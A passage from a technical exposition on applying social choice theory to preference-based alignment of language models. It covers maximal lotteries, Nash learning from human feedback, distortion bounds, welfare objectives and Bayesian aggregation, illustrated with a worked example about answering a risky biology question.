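- against F: 0.20 p(R) ≥ 0.30 p(G)
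- against G: 0.30 p(F) ≥ 0.50 p(R)
- against R: 0.50 p(G) ≥ 0.20 p(F)

Combined, the first two inequalities give p(F) ≥ 2.5 p(G), and the third gives 2.5 p(G) ≥ p(F). All three must therefore hold with equality, and the only solution is 50 per cent F, 20 per cent G and 30 per cent R. This lottery's expected margin is 0.2 × (−0.30) + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0 against F, 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.50 = 0 against G, and −0.5 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0 against R.

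Borda's rule picks G because of its large margin over R, but the lottery gives G the smallest probability. In the game, that margin only counts when the opponent names R, and the opponent can instead name F, which beats G by 0.30. In a three-way cycle, each reply's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so R's narrow lead over F gives G a small probability.

### Clear winners and copies

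A reply that beats every other by a majority is a *Condorcet winner*, and the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. In the earlier 60–40 example, Borda's rule picks B, but the lottery always picks A, the majority's first choice. The probabilities are therefore not proportional to support, and a 51 per cent majority with the same first choice gets it every time.

Adding an exact copy of an option does not change the other options' chances of being chosen. If the list contains two versions of G that tie with each other and do equally well against every other option, they can split G's 20 per cent in any proportion, while F keeps 50 per cent and R keeps 30. Under Borda's rule, adding the same copy made F win.

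Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can still change the lottery, however close it is to the original. Suppose a reworded G does one percentage point better than the old one against both F and R, and a majority prefers the new wording. The old version drops from 20 per cent to 0, the new one gets 20, and F and R move to 52 and 28. F and R change little because the margins are wide. When two replies are nearly tied, a near-copy can shift all the weight from one to the other. If 501 of 1,000 people prefer a full answer to a refusal, and these are the only options, the full answer gets all the weight. A slightly more courteous refusal that wins over three of those people beats the full answer by 502 to 498. If a majority also prefers it to the old refusal, it gets all the weight instead.

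### How often is there no winner?

A lottery helps only when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that in that case, barring ties, the maximal lottery gives a nonzero probability to at least three replies.

Their earlier figures were for cycles, which can exist even when one reply beats all the others (a Condorcet winner). They also calculate how fast the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks as the number of replies, n, grows in the Luce model with bounded weights. It falls roughly as 1/√n with three annotators, and roughly as 1/n with any even number of annotators. This holds even if one reply has a much larger weight than the others, as long as there are enough replies.

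Long lists of replies usually have no majority winner, yet training that fully maximises scalar rewards still tends to settle on one reply. These probabilities come from models of random rankings, however, and don't measure how often cycles occur in actual feedback. A small panel may also lack a winner only because of who happens to be on it, so a lottery computed from three annotators may reflect sampling error.

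Measuring how often majority cycles actually occur requires many votes on every pair of replies from a short list. Checking those votes for a cycle is easy, because Liu and colleagues show that any list with a majority cycle contains a cycle of three replies, provided there are no ties.

### From replies to policies

Nobody can list every reply a language model might give, so the linear program doesn't apply directly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turns the same game into a training method. It replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two replies and estimates the share of people who would prefer the first. The preference model can represent a cycle because it doesn't have to score replies individually.

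The players are now two policies. Each generates a reply to the same prompt, and P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers the reply from π to the one from π′. Training looks for the policy with the best worst case:

π* = the policy that maximises the minimum, over all π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

When both players use this policy, neither can do better by changing alone, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that for a fixed list of replies, the solution is a maximal lottery. The result also holds when people are indifferent, as long as they choose at random.

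A preference model has an advantage over a reward model when training runs in several rounds. The true win rate between two replies stays the same whatever else is in the dataset, whereas a reward score depends on which replies were compared in the training data. Munos and colleagues therefore expect that developers can keep a preference model and add to it, although one trained on limited data will still be less accurate on unfamiliar replies.

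Like reward-based training, the practical version penalises departures from the base model, μ. The payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ)

where KL is the divergence introduced earlier and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium. In it, a reply's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(m/(2τ)), where m is the reply's expected majority margin against the equilibrium policy itself. The formula resembles the one for reward training, but m changes as the policy changes. For the three replies, solving it numerically gives these percentages for F, G and R:

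| Base model | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 33 | 44, 32, 24 | 51, 21, 28 |
| 60, 10, 30 | 51, 12, 37 | 49, 19, 32 |

With a weak penalty, both base models end up near the maximal lottery. Reward training from the even base model, with β at 50, gave G 97 per cent.

### Training by self-play

In *self-play*, the policy competes with itself. It generates two replies to a prompt, the preference model compares them, and training makes the likely winner more probable. But if the policy mostly gives full answers, refusals win and become more common. Guidance then starts to beat the refusals, and full answers start to beat the guidance. The policy can keep circling the equilibrium, so that only its average over training gets close. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) explains that deploying the average of a language model's policies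 would take enormous storage and computation, so the final policy itself has to converge.

Munos and colleagues achieve this with an algorithm called Nash-MD, which trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the base model. They prove that after T steps, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), provided the algorithm can adjust each reply's probability separately.

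They tested it on summarising text, with Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge. The best version, trained against an opponent that was mostly the current policy, beat an RLHF baseline 59.8 per cent of the time. Pure self-play won 48.9 per cent of the time, and training against the base model alone won 14.8 per cent. The researchers said the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is superior, because the two relied on different learned models and they had not tuned every method. The 59.8 per cent figure is also the best of a dozen variants, and a test with a single AI judge can't show how well a method handles disagreement among people. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, still cites this result.

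Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that training doesn't need a separate opponent, because one player's gain is the other's loss and two copies that start identical and learn by the same rule make identical updates. Their method, SPO, rewards each output by its win rate against other recent outputs of the same policy. With three options and three groups whose majorities formed a cycle, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training on a reward model usually settled on one option. Their other experiments used simulated robots. When they randomly flipped some of the preference labels, SPO matched reward modelling on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others, perhaps because a learned reward model averages out noise.

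Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied SPO to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and prompted it to name its favourite of three colours. The training data came from simulated people. When their majority preferences formed a cycle, the model named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF version always named the same one. In another test, three out of five people ranked the colours blue, red, green, and the other two ranked them red, green, blue. The SPO model chose blue. The RLHF model chose red, as Borda's rule would, but switched to blue when green was removed. These results confirm the theory for a choice among three one-word replies, where finding an equilibrium is much easier than it is over open-ended text.

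In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) found that plain self-play may become unstable when the penalty for moving away from the base model is too weak. Their method, Nash Prox, keeps the policy close to both the base model and a running average of its own earlier versions. They prove convergence for an idealised version and report competitive results on language models.

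Another weakness of self-play is that it only compares replies that the policies generate. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which a standard method needs a number of samples proportional to e^(1/(4τ)) to find a good reply that the base model rarely produces. At τ = 0.01, that factor is about 72 billion. They add a second policy that seeks out poorly explored opponents, and their practical version outperformed the RLHF and Nash baselines they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same amount of compute.

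### Which axioms survive training?

The base model affects the result of all these methods, so ordinary voting theory doesn't quite fit them. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, treat a training method as a rule that takes the base model's probabilities and a preference profile and returns new probabilities. They compare Nash learning with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. At DPO's optimum, as in reward training, each reply's new probability is proportional to its base probability times an exponential of its Bradley–Terry score. They also include a rule that replaces the Bradley–Terry score with the Borda score.

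| Rule | Monotonicity | Involvement | Commutativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional Borda | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| DPO | Keeps | Loses | Keeps |
| Nash learning | Keeps only if τ ≥ 3/8 | Loses | Loses |

*Monotonicity* requires that moving a reply up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability. Maximal lotteries violate it. Suppose five of the 35 people rank the biology replies G, F, R instead of G, R, F. F's probability is then 55.6 per cent. If those five move F to first place, its probability falls to 50 per cent. The move widens F's margin over G, which in a three-way cycle raises the probability of R, the reply that beats F. A strong enough penalty prevents such reversals by holding the policy near the base model. The threshold is 1/8 if everyone ranks all the replies, and 3/8 if some rankings may be incomplete. Munos and colleagues used a penalty of 0.008, far below either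 threshold.

*Involvement* requires that adding someone who ranks a reply first does not lower its probability, and that adding someone who ranks it last does not raise it. DPO fails this requirement, which is surprising because it orders replies by Borda score when the base model gives every reply equal probability and everyone ranks them all. Borda scores determine the order of the fitted scores but not the gaps between them, and a new participant's ranking of the other replies can change those gaps. In one case with Mistral Nemo as the base model, adding a person who ranked a reply first cut its probability from 87 to 27 per cent.

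*Commutativity* requires that training on two batches of preferences gives the same result in either order. Holliday and colleagues split one prompt's annotators into two batches and applied Nash learning in both orders. Almost all the probability went to a single reply each time, but which reply depended on the order. Developers who train in stages would need to choose the order deliberately.

The researchers then looked for violations in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of 1,399 preference profiles, each covering four replies and about 17 people on average. They considered profiles in which one person could change a probability by at least one percentage point. There were between 13 and 332 of these, depending on the settings. Nash learning violated monotonicity in about 5 per cent of them at τ = 0.01 and in none at τ = 0.1. DPO at its usual setting violated involvement in 14 to 20 per cent. Order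 effects were more common. At τ = 0.01, Nash learning showed them in at least 18 per cent of all profiles, with a median shift in probability of 35 percentage points or more.

Most of these calculations start from base models that give almost all their probability to one of the four replies, and some violations were smaller with base models that spread their probability more evenly. In experiments that trained real models, DPO matched the theory closely. Nash-MD usually did too, but it sometimes missed a reply with strong support because the base model almost never produced it, another case of the exploration problem.

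Proportional Borda satisfies all three axioms, but it can override a majority's first choice, and copies can change its winner. The lottery's advantages matter more if a developer expects many paraphrases and trains once, but its sensitivity to order is a serious drawback if feedback arrives in batches over months.

### Should chance decide?

Many people would object to settling a moral or safety question by chance. Someone who is refused an answer can reasonably ask why, and "the draw went against you" doesn't explain why the refusal was right.

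A related objection is that users can get around the lottery on a safety question by asking again. If the system gives the full answer half the time, a user who asks five times has about a 97 per cent chance of getting it at least once, so the 30 per cent weight on refusal protects almost nobody. The developer could instead make one draw and apply the result to every such request, but then the 35 people who most fear the full answer would face an even chance that the system always gives it.

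Swamy and colleagues defend randomising by arguing that it never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. With the biology replies, no group gets its worst outcome more than half the time. On the 0-to-1 utilities used earlier, the lottery gives the groups of 40, 35 and 25 an average of 0.62, 0.44 and 0.45, whereas always giving guidance yields 0.6, 1 and 0. Guidance has the higher overall average, at 0.59 against about 0.51, but the group of 25 gets no utility from it. The defence fails when there is a Condorcet winner, because the lottery then picks the same reply every time, and up to half the population may dislike it.

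Another reply is that a fixed answer can be just as arbitrary as a lottery. In a cycle, a reward model has to rank some response first, and when the scores are close, noise in the data may decide which. A lottery makes the probabilities explicit and, as Halpern and colleagues report, has the smallest worst-case loss of welfare, up to lower-order terms, of any rule that uses only anonymous Bradley–Terry comparisons. Language models also already choose their words partly at random. But many more people would mind chance deciding whether to release hazardous detail than the few who mind it choosing between two phrasings of an answer.

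These replies are most convincing when people could accept every option in the lottery. For the biology question, that suggests setting safety limits first and using the lottery only for the options that meet everyone's minimum. If those limits excluded the full answer, the cycle would disappear, and the lottery would select guidance with certainty because it beats refusal by 75 to 25.

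## Choosing a welfare objective and measuring the loss

Majority margins show how many people prefer one reply to another, but not how much the difference matters to them. To judge how well a rule serves people, a developer needs a *welfare objective*, a function that combines everyone's utilities into one number. The most common choice is the sum, or equivalently the average. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for it.

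### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

In 1955 Harsanyi asked what collective preferences over lotteries must look like if they are as coherent as one person's and respect unanimity. His theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function uᵢ represents them.
- The collective preferences satisfy the same axioms, so a function W represents them.
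- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.

W therefore equals w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ plus a constant. If society must also prefer one lottery to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive.

The proof starts from the third assumption, which implies that W depends on a lottery only through the list of people's expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries in any proportions gives the corresponding weighted average of each person's expected utility, and of W as well. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves this way. The result does not conflict with Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi uses utilities and considers a single profile. He also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

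The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the utility table used earlier, the group of 40 rates the full answer (F), the general guidance (G) and the refusal (R) at 1, 0.6 and 0. The group of 35 rates them at 0, 1 and 0.8, and the group of 25 at 0.3, 0 and 1. If everyone has equal weight, guidance has the highest average, 0.59. Refusal wins if each of the 25 has a weight of 1.5 and everyone else has a weight of 1, and the full answer wins if instead each of the 40 has a weight of 2. Unanimity can't decide between the options, because there are no two lotteries that all three groups rank the same way.

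Choosing the weights amounts to comparing utilities between people. For Harsanyi, a rating of 0.6 for guidance means that a person is indifferent between getting guidance for certain and taking a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the full answer and a 40 per cent chance of refusal. Doubling all of that person's ratings doubles their influence on the sum without changing the attitude to gambles that the ratings describe.

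Amartya Sen objected that these utilities represent choices under risk and needn't measure how well off anyone is. A cautious person may rate guidance at 0.6 because they dislike gambling, even though it does them much less than 60 per cent as much good as the full answer. If well-being is a nonlinear function of Harsanyi's utility, a weighted sum of utilities is not a weighted sum of well-being, and the theorem gives no reason to maximise total well-being. A defender can reply that the risks people would take for something are good evidence of how much it matters to them, but this is an additional assumption. The scores used in RLHF are even further from a measure of well-being, because Bradley–Terry scores reflect how consistently people choose one reply over another, not the risks they would take to get it.

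The economist Peter Diamond questioned the second assumption. Suppose two people have equal claims to something only one can have, and society is indifferent about who gets it. Harsanyi's axioms then require society to be indifferent between giving it to one of them outright and tossing a coin, though the coin seems fairer. Likewise, a lottery over replies never has a higher average utility than the best single reply, because the lottery's average utility is a weighted average of the replies' average utilities. Randomising for fairness therefore requires a different objective.

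### The product and the worst-off group

The *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's expected utilities together. In the example it is the 40's utility to the power 40, times the 35's to the power 35, times the 25's to the power 25. A utility near zero drags the whole product towards zero, so the rule never leaves a group with nothing if it can avoid it, but larger groups still count for more. The *maximin* rule, which makes the lowest utility as high as possible, ignores group size. The three objectives choose as follows:

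| Objective | Chance of F, G, R (%) | Utility of the 40, 35, 25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0, 100, 0 | 0.60, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Nash product | 24, 41, 35 | 0.49, 0.69, 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Maximin | 40, 20, 40 | 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 | 0.52 |

Giving every group the same utility lowers average utility by 0.07 compared with maximizing the sum, and most of that loss falls on the 35. Maximizing the product lowers the average by less and still raises the utility of the 25 from 0 to 0.42.

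Each objective relies on different comparisons between people. Adding a constant to one group's utilities never changes which reply has the highest sum, but multiplying them can. If the 25 doubled their utilities, refusal would average 0.78 and overtake guidance. Doubling a group's utilities doesn't affect the result under the product, but adding a constant can. If the 25 added 0.5 to each of theirs, the chance of guidance would rise from 41 to 88 per cent, because they would no longer seem at risk of getting nothing. A developer who uses the product therefore has to decide what a utility of zero means. In Nash's original bargaining problem, it is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Maximin is sensitive to both adding and multiplying.

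The product and maximin objectives also depend on how utilities vary between people, so a developer who uses either needs one of the richer kinds of feedback described earlier, such as two linked answers from each person.

### What the voting rules lose

Borda's rule and the maximal lottery use only win rates, so their choices can't respond to a change in utilities that leaves the win rates alone. Suppose the rankings stay the same but the 40 now rate F, G and R at 1, 0.1 and 0, the 35 at 0, 1 and 0.9, and the 25 at 0.9, 0 and 1. The 40 now find guidance almost useless, and the 25 would be nearly as happy with a full answer as with a refusal. These voters always pick the reply they prefer, without noise, so the win rates are the same as before. Average utility changes a great deal:

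| Outcome | Original utilities | New utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.475 | 0.625 |
| General guidance (Borda's choice) | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Refusal | 0.53 | 0.565 |
| Maximal lottery (50% F, 20% G, 30% R) | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Borda's rule loses nothing in the first case and 38 per cent of the achievable welfare in the second. The lottery loses about 13 per cent in the first case and about 10 per cent in the second.

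Suppose every group rates its best reply 1 and its worst 0. The rankings then leave only its rating of the middle reply unknown, so we can work out the worst case for guidance and for the lottery. Guidance does worst when the 40 rate it close to 0 and the 25 rate the full answer close to 1. The full answer then averages about 0.65 and guidance 0.35, a ratio of 1.86. The lottery does worst when the 40 rate guidance close to 1 and the other two groups rate their middle reply close to 0. Guidance then averages about 0.75 and the lottery 0.425, a ratio of 1.76.

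### Distortion

This kind of worst-case ratio is the *distortion* mentioned earlier. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the idea for elections in 2006, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapted it to training from human feedback. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and write A(x) for the average utility of reply x in the population. A rule f sees comparisons from n randomly chosen people and returns a reply or a lottery. Its distortion is

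dist(f) = the worst case, over all populations, of (highest A(x) of any reply) / (expected A of what f returns)

in the limit as n grows. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that f may deliver only half the achievable welfare.

In the classic results, which assume voters answer without noise, any rule that picks a single winner from m options can lose welfare by a factor that grows as m². Even the best lottery rule can lose a factor that grows as √m, and the loss under Borda's rule has no finite bound.

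Gölz and colleagues obtain much better bounds by assuming that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in which the same reliability factor, η, multiplies every utility gap. A larger η means that people more reliably choose the reply they prefer. Utilities differ by at most 1, and if people choose a reply they rate 1 over one they rate 0 in 99 per cent of cases, η is about 4.6.

The bounds all involve one quantity:

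K = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

K is about 1.08 when η is 1, 2.34 when η is 4.6, and 5 when η is 10. For large η it is close to η/2. Gölz and colleagues prove three results:

- If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below K when there are many replies.
- Maximal lotteries have a distortion of exactly K, so no rule has a better guarantee.
- Borda's rule, and hence reward-model training without a penalty for leaving the base model, has a distortion of at most K². For large η it is at least about η, twice that of the lottery.

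At η = 4.6, the lottery guarantees at least 43 per cent of the achievable welfare, while the proven guarantee for Borda's rule is only 18 per cent. Nobody has closed the gap between η and η² for Borda's rule.

The guarantee gets worse as people become more reliable, because their mistakes are informative. People make them more often when the replies are close in value. As η rises, the mistakes disappear and the noise-free case returns. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the 100 voters in the table above.

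### Why the bounds hold

Win rates can't reveal average welfare exactly because the logistic curve isn't a straight line, and K measures how far it is from one. The curve is steepest at a gap of zero, where its slope is η/4. Its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1 is smaller by a factor of K. Gölz and colleagues use these two slopes to bound every win rate:

P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ (η/4) × (A(x) − A(y)/K)

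Let x come from the maximal lottery and let y be the reply with the highest average utility. The lottery doesn't lose to any reply in expectation, so the left side, averaged over the lottery, is at least zero. The right side is therefore also at least zero, so the lottery's average utility is at least 1/K of the best reply's.

A Borda winner has a higher average win rate against the whole list than the best reply does, but it may still lose to that reply head to head. The proof for Borda's rule therefore takes two steps, one comparing each reply with the rest of the list, and each step loosens the bound by a factor of up to K.

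The lower bound comes from a population that produces the same win rates as an indifferent one. With η at 4.6, suppose 19 per cent of people rate one special reply at 1 and the others at 0, while 81 per cent rate the special reply at 0 and the others at 0.1. The large group's mild preference and the small group's strong one cancel, so every pair splits 50–50. The special reply has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but with one comparison per person no rule can do better than chance at finding it. The ratio here is 2.3, and it approaches K as the large group's preference weakens.

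A rule could in principle do better by linking several answers from each person. But Gölz and colleagues show that the same lower bound applies to every rule that gives a reply no more than an equal share of the probability when that reply loses to all the others. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries both meet this condition. The condition is sensible in elections, but here it prevents a rule from choosing the special reply when that reply narrowly loses every contest.

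These guarantees concern the worst case, so they don't rank the rules on ordinary cases. Suppose the 100 people in the biology example answer with noise, at η = 4.6. Borda's rule then picks the best reply under both sets of utilities. Under the second set, the 25 are so close to indifferent between F and R that they pick F 39 per cent of the time. This raises F's win rate against R from 40 to almost 50 per cent and makes F the Borda winner. The maximal lottery still falls short of the best reply, by 11 per cent under the first set and 10 per cent under the second, where it puts all its weight on R because R beats F by 50.2 to 49.8.

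Public leaderboards for language models have the same problem. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fitted one Bradley–Terry model to the votes of people with very different tasks, so its top-ranked language model could in theory be far less useful on average than another on the list. They add that the site compares new and highly ranked models more often, which could make this worse.

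### When training has to stay near the base model

In practice, training penalises departures from the base model, so it can't always reach the best reply. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare each method with the best policy within a fixed KL divergence of the base model. Nash learning, the language-model version of the maximal lottery, still has a distortion of K for any base model and any KL limit. The proof is nearly the same, because the best policy within the limit is one of the opponents that the Nash policy doesn't lose to.

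RLHF can do much worse. Suppose there are three replies, a, b and c, and η is 10. Almost everyone rates a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, but one person in 1,000 rates b at 1 and the other two at 0. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the scores of a and b depend on how often each beats c. Reply b beats c about 0.10 per cent of the time, because of the few people who prefer it, and a beats c about 0.06 per cent of the time. The reward model therefore scores b higher, although a has about 100 times its average utility.

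This is harmless if training can move to c, which almost everyone likes best. But if the base model practically never produces c, the penalty prevents that, and training shifts towards b. Gölz and colleagues use examples like this to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. If the developer chooses the two replies in each pair in a correlated way, the distortion is unbounded.

These examples rely on a mismatch between the replies that people compare and the replies that the base model produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) studies the case without this mismatch. According to the summary in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to η if both replies in every pair are independent draws from the base model and the developer clips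 extreme reward scores before training on them. Nash learning's distortion also grows in proportion to η, but with a different constant. For a developer who already uses RLHF, collecting fresh comparisons from the current base model is probably easier than switching to a new training method.

With a penalty instead of a fixed limit, the guarantee compares Nash learning with policies that move no further from the base model than Nash learning's own policy does. A method that never changed the base model would pass this test perfectly, so the guarantee doesn't show whether the penalty was too strong.

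### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the maximin rule to language models. The method first groups annotators using an alternating procedure much like that of Chidambaram and colleagues, but it fits a reward model to each group and assigns each annotator to only one group. In each training round, it then identifies the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest expected score and updates the policy to raise that score.

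They motivate the method with what they call an impossibility theorem, which gives a lower bound on how much worse a group scores under ordinary RLHF than under a policy made just for it. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population falls, which explains why small, unusual groups fare badly. But when groups want different things, any single policy, including a maximin policy, falls short of some group's ideal, so the theorem alone is not an argument for maximin.

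In a test with GPT-2, 80 per cent of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger test with annotators simulated by GPT-4, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority fell from 70 to 42 per cent as the ratio of the two groups rose from 1:1 to 10:1.

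The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, a language model, and measured how often GPT-4, judging on behalf of each group, preferred its answers to those of the original model. For one pair of groups the win rates were:

| Training | First group (%) | Second group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 |

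MaxMin-RLHF was trained on evenly split groups, so the 1:1 row is the closer comparison, and the advantage is smaller there. With only 50 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. The results for two other pairs of groups are in the same direction.

These groups were easy to reconcile because a review can be both short and positive. No reply to the biology question pleases everyone, so the method's result would depend on how it compares the groups' scores. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices but could change whether it counts as the worst off. A developer has to set the zero and the scale before using the scores to identify the worst-off group.

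An alternative is MORLHF, which trains on a weighted sum of several rewards and so needs the weights that Harsanyi's theorem does not specify. *MPO* (2025) reports that both approaches have practical limitations and proposes a post-processing method instead.

### Fairness without comparing utilities

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, try to avoid comparing utilities between people. For each person, they measure the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better than the chosen one. Multiplying a person's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change this share. A policy is *q-quantile fair* if the share is at least q for everyone.

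For a system that acts over many steps, they describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a geometric solid, and the share is a ratio of volumes. They prove that some policy always achieves a q of at least 1/e (about 37 per cent), and that no higher minimum can be guaranteed in general. The solid's centre of mass is one such policy, but it doesn't depend on people's preferences, so their algorithm searches for the policy with the highest q. It tries different values of q, using a linear program to check whether any policy can satisfy everyone at each value.

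In the biology example, the possible policies are the lotteries over F, G and R, which form a triangle. With three replies, the theorem guarantees a lottery that each group likes at least as much as 44 per cent of all lotteries. An even lottery achieves 45 per cent, and the best lottery, which gives F, G and R about 31, 38 and 31 per cent, achieves 49. On the original utilities, the best lottery gives the three groups 0.54, 0.62 and 0.40, which is close to the Nash product's result even though the rule does not depend on group size.

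Alamdari and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. Five people each cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers scaled each person's penalty for an incident at random. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. It was 0.44 for the sum of rewards, 0.29 for maximin and 0.02 for the quantile method. A version of Borda's rule that also counts shares of policies did almost as well, at 0.02. The sum and maximin used raw rewards, while the index used rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The experiment therefore shows how unequal outcomes can be when scales are arbitrary, but not that the sum is unfair when people's scales are comparable.

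Measuring by volume brings back the problem of copies. If the list contains a second version of general guidance, a random lottery gives guidance more weight on average. The 25 rank guidance last, so they then prefer any given lottery to a larger share of the other lotteries, which makes them seem easier to satisfy. For a language model, the developer would also have to estimate volumes in a space with a dimension for every possible reply to every prompt.

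### A guarantee for every group

Even under the rule with the best possible distortion, a group can do badly while the average is good. Brodkey and colleagues extend the bound to possibly overlapping groups that the developer names in advance, such as age groups or professions. Their method, GLHF, lets the system give different lotteries to different people. It guarantees each group a distortion of at most K, up to sampling error, measured against the best single lottery for that group.

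GLHF keeps a lottery for each group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries of all the groups they belong to. After each comparison, the method updates all of those lotteries and gives more weight to the ones beating the current mixture. One comparison per person is enough. The number of people required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite reply, and the limit on departures from the base model allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

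The researchers tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one noise-free comparison per person. For the worst-served of six groups, distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 with a random choice of coffee, so Nash learning on the whole population served that group worse than choosing at random. In a second test, a language model playing different characters rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The corresponding figures were 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for a random choice. The theory guarantees nothing for noise-free voters, so these methods can perform much better on real populations than in the worst case.

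Giving different people different answers can also produce higher average utility than any one lottery used for everyone. If the system could recognise the three groups in the biology example, it could give each its favourite reply and raise average utility to 1. But this average leaves out the "nosy" preferences people have about what others are told.

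## Combining people who disagree about facts as well as values

Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but people who argue about whether an AI system is safe rarely agree on them. For example, a virologist and a security analyst might have to decide together whether a system should answer risky biology questions in full. Both put the benefit at 1 unit. The virologist thinks serious misuse has a 1 per cent chance and would do 60 units of harm. The analyst thinks it has a 30 per cent chance but would do only 2 units of harm. Each expects 0.6 units of harm, so each prefers the full answer by 0.4 units.

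The average of these final preferences is also 0.4, which hides the disagreement. If a convincing study showed that the chance of misuse was 5 per cent, the virologist's expected harm would rise to 3 and she would switch to refusal, while the analyst's would fall to 0.1. The choices used to train reward models have the same defect, because a click on the refusal doesn't show whether the annotator thinks misuse is likely or thinks it would be terrible.

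The panel could instead average the probabilities and the harms separately. The chance of misuse is then 15.5 per cent and the harm is 31 units, so the expected harm is 4.8 units. The panel therefore refuses to answer, although both members wanted it to answer. Howard Raiffa noticed in 1968 that averaging expert advice this way can overturn a unanimous choice, and he thought the separate averages gave the right decision.

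### Why unanimity leads to a dictator

To maximise expected utility, a person needs a probability for each possible state of the world and a utility for each outcome. Each option leads to one outcome in each state. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked whether a group could decide in the same way. They required the group's probabilities to depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on their utilities. They also required the group to adopt any probability that all members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that a group meeting these requirements must take its probabilities from a single member.

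Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) drops the requirement to combine beliefs and values separately, but still reaches a dictatorship. The result holds even for a single profile of preferences, whereas Arrow's theorem requires a rule that handles every possible profile. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the simplest version, for two people who have different probabilities and whose utility functions are not rescaled versions of each other. If the group maximises expected utility and follows every strict preference they share, it must copy both the probabilities and the utilities of one of them. If it must also follow either person's strict preference when the other is indifferent, no solution exists.

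In the proof, p₁ and p₂ are the two people's probabilities, u₁ and u₂ are their utilities, and p₀ and u₀ are the group's probabilities and utilities. Some neutral outcome has utility 0 for everyone.

1. As in Harsanyi's theorem, unanimity makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with weights a₁ and a₂.
2. Take an option that gives outcome x in state s and the neutral outcome in every other state. The weighted sum becomes p₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(x).
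3. An option that gives x in every state involves no uncertainty, so u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x).
4. Substituting the third equation into the second gives a₁u₁(x)(p₀(s) − p₁(s)) + a₂u₂(x)(p₀(s) − p₂(s)) = 0.

Since neither utility function is a multiple of the other, step 4 can hold for every outcome only if both terms are zero. Each person therefore either has zero weight or has the group's probabilities. Two people with different probabilities can't both match the group, so one of them has zero weight.

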